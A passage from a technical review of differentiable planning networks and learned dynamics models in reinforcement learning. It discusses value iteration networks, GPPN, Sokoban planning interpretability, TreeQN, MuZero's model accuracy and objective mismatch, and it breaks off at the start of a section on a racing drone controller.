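Researchers have described the VIN's reward map in different ways. Tamar and colleagues found one that was easy to read. In *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning*, Nie, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained a VIN on mazes and called its reward map messy. The VIN's values were also less sharp at the edges of obstacles than the true values. In the mazes with headings, Ishida and Henriques found that some of the VIN's highest values were inside obstacles, and their example robot kept turning back and forth between two headings. They say the reward map has no direct interpretation in these mazes because the VIN uses one map for every action and heading.

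These are judgements by eye, and the last two come from researchers presenting a rival design. Still, they suggest that a clear map among scattered obstacles doesn't guarantee a clear one in a maze.

Even a clear reward map reveals little about the dynamics a network has learned. In a VIN, the penalties at walls only make up for what the kernels can't represent, and the map doesn't show whether the kernels are correct, reversed or inconsistent.

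A clear reward map can also show a different goal from the expert's. When CALVIN explores a maze, it gives high rewards to cells it hasn't seen yet, and these rewards disappear once the target comes into view. The expert didn't seek out unexplored cells. It had the full map and took the shortest path to the target. The network isn't given the target's location, and without it the expert's moves look like a search, which is what the reward map describes.

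Nie and colleagues took the opposite approach with their network, CIN, by fixing the reward at +10 for the goal and −0.5 for every other cell instead of learning it. A small network uses the 3 by 3 patch around each cell to predict where each move leads, so CIN learns only the transitions. On 45 by 45 mazes, CIN found a path to the goal from 99.1% of states, compared with 72.1% for a VIN and 95.2% for GPPN. Its values closely resembled the optimal ones.

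But for those results, Nie and colleagues trained the transitions directly on the outcomes of random moves, while the other networks learned from an expert. Correct transitions and a correct reward give correct values. Their experiment with imitation alone is more relevant here. On 15 by 15 mazes, CIN learned faster than a VIN, and its results varied less between training runs. Because the reward was fixed, CIN could match the expert only by learning better transitions. They did not publish a comparison of the learned and real transitions, which would have shown whether imitation recovered the real ones.

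### Testing what the numbers do

A picture can show that a kernel looks like a move, but to test whether the network uses it as one, researchers change numbers inside the network and observe the effect. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has no built-in planner and was trained by reinforcement learning, without an expert.

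They found that 59 of its 96 internal channels hold planned paths. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will later move right from that square. The kernels that connect these channels extend a path one square at a time in the channel's direction, so they encode how each move changes position. Negative numbers at walls stop the path. The network thus learned to store moves in the kernels and obstacles in a separate map, much as a VIN does.

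Several interventions support this account. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the movement channels made the agent switch to a move the researchers chose in 88.1% of cases. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. These results are stronger evidence of working dynamics than any of the pictures from differentiable planners, although the researchers describe what they found as only part of a transition model.

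Another method works backwards from the values. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, take an agent's Q-values and rewards for several goals and search for transitions that make them consistent. For each goal g, the transitions must satisfy

Σ P(s'|s,a) [ r_g(s') + γ V_g(s') ] = Q_g(s,a)

With only one goal, this method may not determine where a move leads. If the goal is in the middle of a five-cell corridor, cells 2 and 4 have the same value, so the Q-value for moving right from cell 1 is consistent with either a step to cell 2 or a jump to cell 4. Adding a second goal at one end of the corridor gives the two cells different values, which shows where the move leads. When moves have random outcomes, the method generally needs as many suitable goals as there are states.

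In practice, fewer goals were often enough. In a simulated building with four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when moves were certain, but it took four when there was wind and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. Letcher and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to reach just four positions. The model they extracted was good enough to plan for target speeds, which the arm had never been trained to reach.

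Their agents learned from known rewards, which limits what the method could reveal about a planner trained by imitation. In the reversed corridor from the first section, the wrong moves, the misplaced reward and the resulting values are consistent with one another, so the method would return the reversed moves that the network learned rather than the corridor's true ones. Recovering the transitions is even harder with less information than Q-values. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) proves that an agent's best actions for every reward in a given class can still leave the transitions undetermined. Rewards that depend on the next state usually determine them, while rewards that depend only on the current state reveal less.

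MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with learned dynamics, has no map to inspect. It represents each position as a list of numbers that have no fixed meaning and are trained to predict values. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that when the model simulates a series of moves, its states usually drift away from the ones it computes from real observations. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added a training objective that lets researchers turn the states back into board positions or screen images. The simulations became less accurate the further ahead they went, but the search corrected for many of the errors. The added objective may have made the states match the real game more closely than an ordinary MuZero's would.

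Inspecting a trained network also requires comparing it with an untrained one. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) recovered transition tables from the internal states of transformers, the type of network behind language models, and measured how far they were from the true tables. In the easiest setting, the error was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Training clearly helped only in a setting of medium difficulty, where the error was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones. In the hardest setting, the trained networks did no better than random states. The pictures from VINs, QMDP-net and CALVIN lack an untrained comparison. It would be useful there because the layers of these planners can only pass value between nearby cells, so a value map that fades smoothly with distance from the goal may result more from that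 design than from anything the kernels learned.

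## What happens when the planner is removed or the task is changed

Reading a network's kernels shows what it has stored, but not whether it needs a transition table to choose good moves. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they remove or loosen one part of the network, retrain it and compare the results. Han and colleagues instead switched off MPAIL2's planner after training, which shows how much the finished policy still relies on it. A transfer test keeps all or part of the trained network and changes the task.

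### Separate kernels for each iteration

A VIN uses the same kernels in every iteration. Tamar and colleagues gave each iteration its own kernels to find out whether any network of that depth would learn to plan. With 20 iterations, this raises the number of weights in the planner from 180 to 3,600. The table shows success rates on 16 by 16 maps.

| Share of training data | Shared kernels | Separate kernels |
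|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

Sharing helped at every dataset size, and most when data were scarce. With all the data, both versions predicted the expert's moves equally well, so prediction error did not show that the version without sharing reached the goal less often.

Even with separate kernels, the VIN did much better than the conventional convolutional network, which succeeded 87.6% of the time on maps of this size. The VIN therefore kept about two thirds of its advantage without a consistent table of moves. Karkus and colleagues' QMDP-net also navigated well with separate kernels.

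### Replacing value iteration with an LSTM

*Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) went further and removed value iteration. In its network, GPPN, each cell of the map holds a list of numbers instead of a single value. An LSTM updates the list from the surrounding cells, using learned gates that control how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. Neither the numbers nor the update has to represent a value or the effect of a move.

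Both networks learned from shortest-path moves in 15 by 15 mazes. Lee and colleagues gave the VIN four times as many channels so that the two networks had similar numbers of weights. The table shows, for three kinds of agent, how often each network found a shortest path from a given starting position in new mazes.

| Training mazes | Four directions: VIN | GPPN | Eight directions: VIN | GPPN | Turn or go forward: VIN | GPPN |
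|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

For the agent that moves in four directions, GPPN's lead over the VIN grew from 2.6 points to 7.5 as the number of training mazes shrank. The lead should have narrowed if the VIN's planning structure helped it learn from less data. For the agent that turns and goes forward, the lead never exceeded one point. Lee and colleagues looked at the VIN's weights and rewards for that agent and could not tell why the VIN did so well.

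GPPN also worked best with wide kernels. For four-direction moves, its best kernel covered 11 by 11 cells, although the agent moves only one cell at a time. A kernel that wide lets information travel five cells per iteration but is hard to read as a table of single moves. The VIN's score, by contrast, fell from 93.9% with a 5 by 5 kernel to 87.6% with an 11 by 11 kernel.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for GPPN's lead. The planning structure may not help a network handle new mazes, or it may help but make the network so hard to train that the benefit doesn't show. They have good evidence that VINs are hard to train. In seven runs on the same four-direction mazes, with smaller networks, the VIN found shortest paths 85.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs. GPPN averaged 98.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

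A variant called Hyper-VIN adds a second network that takes the maze as input and predicts separate kernels for every cell. Hyper-VIN can represent blocked moves, so some setting of its weights carries out exact value iteration. With the true model and 20 iterations, value iteration found 94.2% of the shortest paths. Hyper-VIN, also with 20 iterations, averaged only 75.1%, so training did not find the better weights that were available.

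This supports the second explanation, as do the later results of DT-VIN and CALVIN, which keep a planning structure but train it with additional losses. CALVIN did far better than GPPN in mazes the agent had to explore, so a planning structure can evidently help when it is trained well.

In the same experiment, 20 iterations of exact value iteration found only 85.1% of the shortest paths for the agent that turns and goes forward, probably because every turn uses up an iteration and the goal's value doesn't reach the more distant starting positions. The VIN found 97.8% with the same number of iterations. It must have learned to spread information faster than the agent's real moves allow, so it wasn't running value iteration on the true model. Good performance doesn't prove that a network uses value iteration or a transition model, even when its designers built it to do so.

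### Networks that plan without a built-in planner

Some networks develop plans without a built-in planner. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train DRC, a network of convolutional LSTM layers that run several times before each move. On 32 by 32 grids, the VIN learned faster at first, solving 80% of maps after a million steps compared with DRC's 30%. After ten million steps, DRC solved 99% and the VIN 97%.

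In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, DRC solved 99% of new levels after a billion steps, while the VIN solved 56%. A VIN is poorly suited to this game because it stores one value per square, as if the agent's position were the whole state, but the best move also depends on where all the boxes are. Guez and colleagues added an encoder and an attention layer to compensate, yet a plain convolutional network still outperformed the VIN, solving 92%. The VIN's result is therefore evidence against using this planner for Sokoban, but only weak evidence about built-in planners in general.

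Guez and colleagues cited DRC's behavior as evidence that it plans. It handles new layouts, learns from fairly little data and improves when it has more time to compute. After it was trained on levels with four boxes, its success rate was only 3.5% lower on levels with seven. When they made it wait a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They trained probes, simple classifiers whose input is the network's internal numbers at one square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given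 only the picture of the board. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time before moving.

A probe shows only that the information is present, so Bush and colleagues also edited it. They built levels with a short route and a long one. At squares on the short route they added the probe's pattern for "never", and at the start of the long route they added its pattern for the direction they wanted. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

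If changing the stored plan changes the route in the predicted way, the network must be using that plan or something closely tied to it. Success rates cannot show this, because any mechanism that produces the right moves gives the same success rate. A probe cannot show it either, because it may pick up a by-product that the network never uses.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how much prediction and influence can differ. Their F1 score penalises both missed and false predictions, and a perfect score is 100. The last column shows how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

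| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Probes predicted the next box slightly better than the agent's direction, but editing either representation had little effect. Only the plan for the boxes clearly steered the agent. The 49.3% figure probably understates that plan's influence, because edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end often failed.

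Researchers disagree about whether DRC also searches, in the sense of comparing several plans. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time and change when they turned out to be blocked, which they interpreted as a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

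The 2025 study of path channels by Taufeeque and colleagues partly reconciles the two views. When a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the other, but both stay active if the researchers cut the connections between them. The network therefore chooses between routes, but apparently not by adding up the reward of each. Its training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the stored paths don't include this penalty. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect the box to the target sooner. A network can thus have a working plan and part of a transition model even if what it stores about its goal differs from the reward it was trained on.

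These agents learned from rewards, so they don't show what a network would learn from expert moves alone. But researchers could use the same method on a planner trained by imitation, where it would be easier because they already know where the reward map is. They could put a high number on an arbitrary square and see whether the agent goes there. This would also test transfer, because it changes the goal and keeps the learned dynamics.

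### New maps

Most transfer tests change only the map. The agent has the same moves and still has to reach a marked goal, but the obstacles, goal and starting point are in new places.

A new map changes the true dynamics, because walls block different moves, but in a VIN it changes only the reward map, which holds the obstacle penalties. Success on a new map shows that the network can recognise walls and goals it hasn't seen before and that its kernels still work with the resulting rewards, but not that the kernels describe real moves. GPPN also succeeds on new maps, without a transition table, so testing on them doesn't distinguish a good imitator from a good model.

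Larger maps are a more demanding test. Nardelli and colleagues point out that a network with shared kernels can run more iterations on a larger map without new weights, as QMDP-net did in real buildings. But a wrong model can pass this test too. The planner with reversed moves from the first section would still give the right move in a corridor of a thousand cells if the network always put the reward at the wrong end.

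### New goals

Goal tests can be more informative if the planner has to combine its old dynamics with a new objective. Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, built a planner that takes its goal from a picture. Their network, UPN, chooses actions in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into two lists of numbers.
2. The planner starts with a random sequence of actions, and a learned dynamics model predicts how each action changes the first list.
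3. The planner measures the distance between the final prediction and the goal's list, and uses its gradient to improve the actions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and outputs the actions.

Training compares these actions with the expert's and sends the error back through all the repetitions to the encoder and the dynamics model. The loss never compares a predicted list with the encoding of the next real image, so the network has to learn its dynamics from expert actions alone.

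Srinivas and colleagues tested UPN on a point robot and a three-link arm, with new goals among familiar obstacles and with both new goals and new obstacles. UPN did better than two imitation networks without a planner, though one of them nearly matched it when given enough demonstrations. As with new maps, this result alone doesn't show whether UPN's learned dynamics are correct.

Their test with extra planning is more informative. Suppose a robot on a line is a distance d from its goal, and an action u moves it by u. The expert chooses u = d. A correct planner encodes the robot's position without changing it and predicts that u will move the robot by u. If the planner starts from u = 0 and follows the gradient of the squared distance to the goal with a step size of 0.5, it reaches u = d after one update, and further updates leave u unchanged.

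Now suppose the encoder doubles every position, so u changes the encoding by 2u, but the dynamics model predicts a change of only 0.5u. The first update still gives u = d, so this planner matches the expert perfectly with the one update used in training. A second update gives 1.75d, and later ones approach 4d, far beyond the goal.

UPN improved with more updates. After training on 20,000 demonstrations of the arm, it succeeded 38.1% of the time with 40 updates and 64.4% with 160. With twice as many demonstrations, it succeeded 64.8% of the time with 40 updates. The expert succeeded 73.1% of the time.

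This is better evidence of learned dynamics than a VIN's success on new maps. If the planned route is predicted to end near the encoded goal and the robot then reaches that goal, the model has correctly predicted where those actions lead. The reward cannot easily hide an error in the dynamics model, because UPN measures distance to the goal in the same encoding that the model predicts. But success confirms only the predicted end points of routes that work, and doesn't test the steps in between or actions that the expert avoids.

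UPN uses one encoding both to predict motion and to measure distance to a goal. A follow-up, *A Data-Efficient Framework for Training and Sim-to-Real Transfer of Navigation Policies* (2018), argues that a good representation for predicting motion may not be the best one for measuring distance. In UPN's arm task, the learned distance accounts for obstacles, so a nearby position behind an obstacle can count as far away. The encoding, like a VIN's reward map, therefore contains information about what the robot can reach, which one would normally expect to find in the dynamics.

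An engineer could also write an entirely new cost function and use it with the old dynamics model. Researchers do this with models they train separately on recorded motion. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) trained models of a simulated walker on standing, walking or running, then tested them on the other tasks. In most transfers, the paper's deterministic model, which predicts a single outcome for each action, earned about as much reward as a model trained for the new task. The exception was a model trained on standing, which did much worse at running, probably because its data contained few fast movements.

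Tests that remove the planner or change the task are rare for planners trained only by imitation, and uncommon even in neighbouring fields. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) tests planners that generate a whole trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one, using objectives introduced only after training. It notes that planners that excel on standard benchmarks struggle with such objectives.

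### New dynamics

A clean test of new dynamics changes only what the actions do. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), which studies planners that predict compressed versions of camera images, tests them this way. It keeps the goal, the starting conditions and the available actions the same, and the agent has to adapt without seeing its score.

*Planning from Images with Deep Latent Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2020) reports a similar test on a simulated pendulum. The researchers reversed the direction of every action in one version, much like swapping the controls in the corridor, and changed the pole's mass from 1 to 0.2 or 1.5 in others. Their dynamics model predicts by comparison with stored examples of motion, so they replaced the old examples with new ones and kept the encoder and the reward model. The agent needed no further training, so its reward model must have been largely independent of the old dynamics.

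The same test is hard to find for a planner that learned both its dynamics and its reward from an expert's actions. The closest is Srinivas and colleagues' transfer between robots, which kept UPN's encoder and discarded its dynamics model. They trained UPN on three-link and four-link arms, with a shared encoder but separate dynamics models. They then trained a five-link arm by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for closeness to the goal in UPN's encoding. In another test, a four-legged robot learned from an encoder trained on a simple point robot. Both robots learned far more successfully than with rewards based on other learned encodings or on plain distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles.

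In a harder arm task with varying goals, reinforcement learning with UPN's reward succeeded 71.1% of the time, while neither UPN's own planner nor the expert it learned from exceeded 51.1%.

These results support the view that such networks mainly solve inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problems, at least judging by what researchers have managed to reuse. Srinivas and colleagues describe their method as a link between IRL and reward shaping. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019), which builds on UPN, also presents the learned distance as a reward for new goals. Training on two arms probably helped, since a reward that must work with two sets of dynamics is less likely to depend on the details of one. But a new robot needs a new dynamics model in any case, so discarding the old one isn't evidence that it was wrong.

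Shen, Zhuo and colleagues (2019) reused learned transitions in *Transfer Value Iteration Networks*. They found that a VIN fails when the agent's set of actions changes, and designed TVIN, a network that copies the kernels for actions the old and new agents share. TVIN freezes each copied kernel except for one learned scaling factor, and learns kernels for the new actions from expert moves. For example, an agent that can move in four directions could pass its kernels to one that can also move diagonally. TVIN learned faster than a VIN trained from scratch and did better on new mazes.

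In that example, the copied kernels might contain real knowledge of the moves. In another transfer, Shen and colleagues paired "east" with "turn left" and "west" with "turn right". Moving east takes the agent to the next cell, whereas turning left changes only its heading, so a correct kernel for one is wrong for the other. Any benefit from this pairing must come from something else, such as the reward network, which TVIN also copies. Repeating the experiment with scrambled kernels and the same reward network would show how much the learned transitions contribute.

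## Planning networks trained by reinforcement learning

Several planning networks learn well by reinforcement learning, which has no expert. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs an expert whose behaviour a reward could explain, so it can't be a complete account of what these networks do. This doesn't show that they learn accurate dynamics, which depends partly on the training signal.

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected. Q-learning trains the network's Q-values to match the rewards that followed each action. The three corridor planners from the first section all choose "down" everywhere and reach the reward at the bottom as fast as possible, so a policy gradient has nothing to improve. Their Q-values differ, though, as the table shows for the cell just above the bottom with a discount factor of 0.9.

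| What the planner holds | Q-value of "down" | Q-value of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| True moves, reward at the bottom | 1 | 0.81 |
| "Up" does nothing, reward at the bottom | 1 | 0.9 |
| Moves reversed, reward at the top | 0.81 | 0 |

Q-learning would detect the reversed planner's error immediately. It would detect the error in the planner with the useless "up" once the agent tried that move. But it would not necessarily correct the table of moves, because a reward of −0.09 for "up" in this cell would lower the value from 0.9 to 0.81 even if the table still showed "up" doing nothing. Training on rewards, like imitation, therefore allows the learned reward to compensate for errors in the learned dynamics. It trains the model to be useful for decisions, but not to be accurate where errors don't affect decisions or returns.

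### Value iteration networks without an expert

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs with a policy-gradient method on grids where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never reaches a distant goal, so training began with the goal next to the agent and moved to longer routes as results improved. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal on new maps.

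| Map | VIN | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 × 16 | 82.5% | 33.1% |

On the larger maps, the convolutional network did much worse even with twice as many training iterations. The built-in planner is clearly valuable without an expert, and more so than with one: after imitation on 16 by 16 maps, the two networks had succeeded 99.3% and 87.6% of the time. (The comparison is rough, because the agent in the imitation experiment had eight moves instead of four.)

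A VIN can also model holes more easily than walls. If the agent can step into a hole and receive a penalty, a move has the same effect next to a hole as on open ground, and the penalty belongs in the reward. A VIN's shared kernels could then be correct almost everywhere. Tamar and colleagues measured only whether the agent reached the goal, so their test doesn't show whether the kernels were correct.

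"Value Iteration Networks" also tests a harder task, in which horizontal and vertical forces push a particle around obstacles. Because there were only 200 training maps, the kernels that represent the dynamics were initially set to the true grid moves, and training then adjusted them. The training algorithm itself found a good controller for each map, and the network then learned to imitate those controllers. On new maps, the particle ended 0.35 from the goal on average with the value iteration network (VIN) and 0.59 with a convolutional network.

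Nardelli and colleagues also tested their MVProp network, which had performed best on every static map, on maps with moving obstacles. In some maps the obstacles moved at random, in others they fell like an avalanche, and in others up to six enemies chased the agent. The networks trained on 8 by 8 maps, but MVProp still worked on 32 by 32 maps and did much better than the VIN. It also learned to steer a unit past enemies in the strategy game *StarCraft*, where the VIN struggled.

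Nardelli and colleagues attribute the *StarCraft* result to a more accurate model of the transitions, but they measured wins and rewards, not the model's accuracy. MVProp computes its values from a single snapshot of the map, so whatever its weights, it cannot represent where an enemy will be three steps later. To compensate, it replans after every move, and it may also learn to treat cells near an enemy as blocked. Both would improve its decisions without making its model of the enemies accurate.

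### TreeQN and its grounding test

VINs and MVProp need a map. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, built a planner for tasks without one, such as Atari video games. Their network, TreeQN, computes a Q-value for each action in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the screen into a list of numbers, 512 of them for Atari.
2. For every action, a learned transition function predicts the next list, and a reward function predicts the immediate reward.
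3. The network repeats step 2 from each predicted list, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, this gives 16 possible futures.
4. A value function scores the futures, and the network works backwards through the tree, adding discounted values to predicted rewards.

At each branching point, TreeQN averages the actions' values, giving more weight to better actions, as the soft planner in *Rover-IRL* does. This lets gradients reach every branch, and Q-learning trains all the parts together through the tree.

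This procedure doesn't force the predicted rewards and states to match the true ones. At a depth of one, the Q-value is the predicted reward plus γ times the value of the predicted state. If γ is 0.9, the true reward is 1 and the true next state is worth 10, the correct Q-value is 1 + 9 = 10. But a predicted reward of 5.5 and a predicted next state worth 5 also give 5.5 + 4.5 = 10.

Farquhar and colleagues tried two additional losses to "ground" the tree in the real game. One compares predicted rewards with the rewards the agent received. In the example, it would force the predicted reward to be 1, so the predicted state would have to be worth 10. Many different states would still fit, because a state's value is a weighted sum of its 512 numbers and many lists of numbers give the same sum. The other loss would remove this ambiguity by comparing each predicted state with the encoder's output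 for the screen that actually followed.

They tested both losses at various strengths on the Atari game *Seaquest*. A moderate reward loss improved the final score, but the state loss didn't help at any strength. They argue that the reward loss helps because the predicted reward is part of the Q-value that the network has to learn anyway. Predicting the next state is not part of the Q-value, so the two objectives may compete. They suggest training the model to predict first and then fine-tuning it inside the planner.

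The result comes from one game and one kind of state loss. The target for that loss, the encoder's own output, also kept changing during training. In informal experiments, training the model to reconstruct the actual screen didn't work well either.

With the reward loss included, TreeQN did better than a standard Q-learning network in most of nine Atari games. With a tree of depth one, it scored 9,302 against 3,465 in *Seaquest* and 107,983 against 71,623 in *Crazy Climber*. Looking further ahead added little. A tree of depth two scored 8,241 and 104,932 in the same games, so most of the gain came from splitting the Q-value into a reward and a next value. But in a simpler box-pushing task, trees of depth two and three learned faster than a tree of depth one and ended with better scores.

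Farquhar and colleagues also looked at the trees and found that some scored sensible action sequences above poor ones, but the agent often did not go on to follow the highest-scoring branch. They note that without the additional losses, TreeQN can be seen as a model-free network that is structured like a tree search but contains no model of the game.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero is the best-known system that learns a model to support its value estimates and decisions. An encoder turns the game position into a list of numbers, and a dynamics function predicts the next list and the reward for any action. A third function estimates the value of a list and which actions look promising. The action estimates, called the policy prior, guide a tree search that tries out action sequences in the model. Training doesn't send gradients through this search, so MuZero is not a differentiable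 planner in the strict sense.

Training runs the model through a stretch of real play, using the actions the agent took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with later rewards and search results, and the policy prior with how often the search tried each action. No part of the loss compares the predicted state with the real next state. *Proper Value Equivalence* interprets a variant of this loss as a way of learning a value-equivalent model, one that gives the right values even if its states are wrong.

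*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts total reward. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. For chosen sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real game would give.

The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect over short sequences, but the error grew steadily with length, even though no sequence was longer than those in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

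The model was less accurate for other behaviour. He et al. tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits how much planning can improve the agent's policy, because a search can't find a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

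To see how much MuZero's model contributes to planning, researchers replaced the learned value estimates in the search with random play inside the model. They also ran the search without the policy prior, so it explored all actions equally. Without the prior, the search worked somewhat in Cart Pole but did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. The policy prior makes MuZero's search more reliable partly because it keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

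He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited extent by finding better plans. However, their measurements don't show that the value-based loss causes the errors, because a model trained on the same play to predict real next states would also have seen few unusual actions. They did not test such a model, but suggest that it might generalise better from little data.

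### Better prediction without better control

Models that learn to predict next states can have the opposite weakness of predicting well but controlling badly, which is the objective mismatch that *DiffTORI* aims to address. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) looked for this mismatch in 1,000 models of a cart with a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. They used each model in the same kind of planner and compared its prediction score with the reward the planner earned. Better predictions on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear relation on data from across the whole range of states and actions.

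They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without hurting the predictions. The reward fell to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. An error too small to affect the average had changed the planner's actions at a critical moment.

Lambert and colleagues contrast model learning in reinforcement learning with classical system identification, which assumes plentiful data from all states and actions, so that a model can become accurate enough for any task. A reinforcement learning agent mostly collects data on the way to its current goal, so its model has gaps, and the prediction score doesn't show whether those gaps affect the agent's performance.

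Giving more weight to data near the best trajectory was a partial remedy that helped when data were scarce. But control got worse when the training data came only from very close to that trajectory, because the planner also has to recover from small deviations. A model therefore needs some accuracy in states that a perfect agent would never visit.

A mismatch can arise even when the dynamics are perfect. The planner in *AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) searches with the true simulator and learns only the value and policy estimates that guide the search. Normally, training makes these estimates more accurate. *AlphaZeroES* instead changes the network's weights at random and moves them in the directions that raise the final score. This gave better scores on all five tasks, even though the estimates barely became more accurate on three of them, including Sokoban and a navigation task.

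Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated the effect of where a model's errors fall. In their grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six describe distractions. Wang and colleagues made models by adding random errors to different numbers in the true dynamics. Two of these models had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model that had errors only in the distractions, compared with 37% with the model that had errors mostly in the important numbers.

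Which numbers matter depends on the task. In a second task, a colour that had been a distraction in the original task showed which of two goals was safe. A model with errors in the colour succeeded 97% of the time on the original task but only 82% on the new one. This is a risk for any model that learns only what its current task requires. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable in a single task, but that dealing with it becomes critical when the environment changes.

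### When a prediction loss helps

Training a model only to predict values can also go wrong. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses like MuZero's can favour a wrong model when the model samples its predictions at random. For example, an action might lead to a state worth 10 with a probability of 60% and otherwise to a state worth 0. The loss is the squared difference between the value of an outcome drawn from the model and the value of one drawn from the world. With the correct model, the outcomes disagree 48% of the time, so the average loss is 48. A model that always predicts the good outcome is wrong only 40% of the time, so its average loss is 40. Training would therefore favour the overconfident model, which gives the action a value of 10 instead of 6.

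Voelcker and colleagues correct this by sampling several outcomes from the model and subtracting their variance from the loss. With a MuZero-style loss, the correction clearly improved results on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on a simulated dog. A model without randomness avoids the problem. They prove that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can give the right expected values one step ahead even when the environment is random.

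A next-state loss can conflict with the value loss. It pushes a model without randomness towards the average next state, whose value may differ from the average value of the possible next states, as in Anand and colleagues' simulated battery. The two losses agree only when the value is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, plus a constant. TreeQN's value function has this form, so the conflict probably doesn't explain why its state loss failed to help.

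In practice, the next-state loss can still be essential. Voelcker and colleagues needed it to get beyond trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. It compares predicted states with the encoder's output for the real ones, much like the loss that brought no benefit in TreeQN. One likely reason for the difference is that value estimates are poor early in training, so the model learns little from a loss based on them. Real next states are informative from the start, especially when rewards are rare.

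Wang and colleagues' grid world shows both the need for broad prediction and its limits. A neural network that learned from random moves had small average errors but never reached the goal, because it had rarely seen the agent pick up a key and had not learned what happens next. With more balanced data, a network that learned to predict all twelve numbers equally well succeeded 75% of the time. Giving extra weight to the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door raised this to 79%. Training on only the six important numbers lowered it to 4%, although that network predicted those six better than any other. When that network planned several steps ahead, its predictions drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

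## Robots and vehicles with built-in planners

A drone racing at 20 metres per second needs a model whose predictions drift very little. Engineers know the physics of drones and cars well, so they can write the equations of motion into the planner and use training for the parts they don't know, usually the cost function.

### A racing drone with known physics

Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, trained a drone to fly through gates without giving it a flight path or an expert to copy. Their paper extends earlier work by three of them, Romero, Song and Scaramuzza. The controller produces each command in four steps:

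1. A neural network receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the relative positions of the next two gates.
2. It outputs a cost for each step of the plan, with a squared and a linear weight for every state and action variable.
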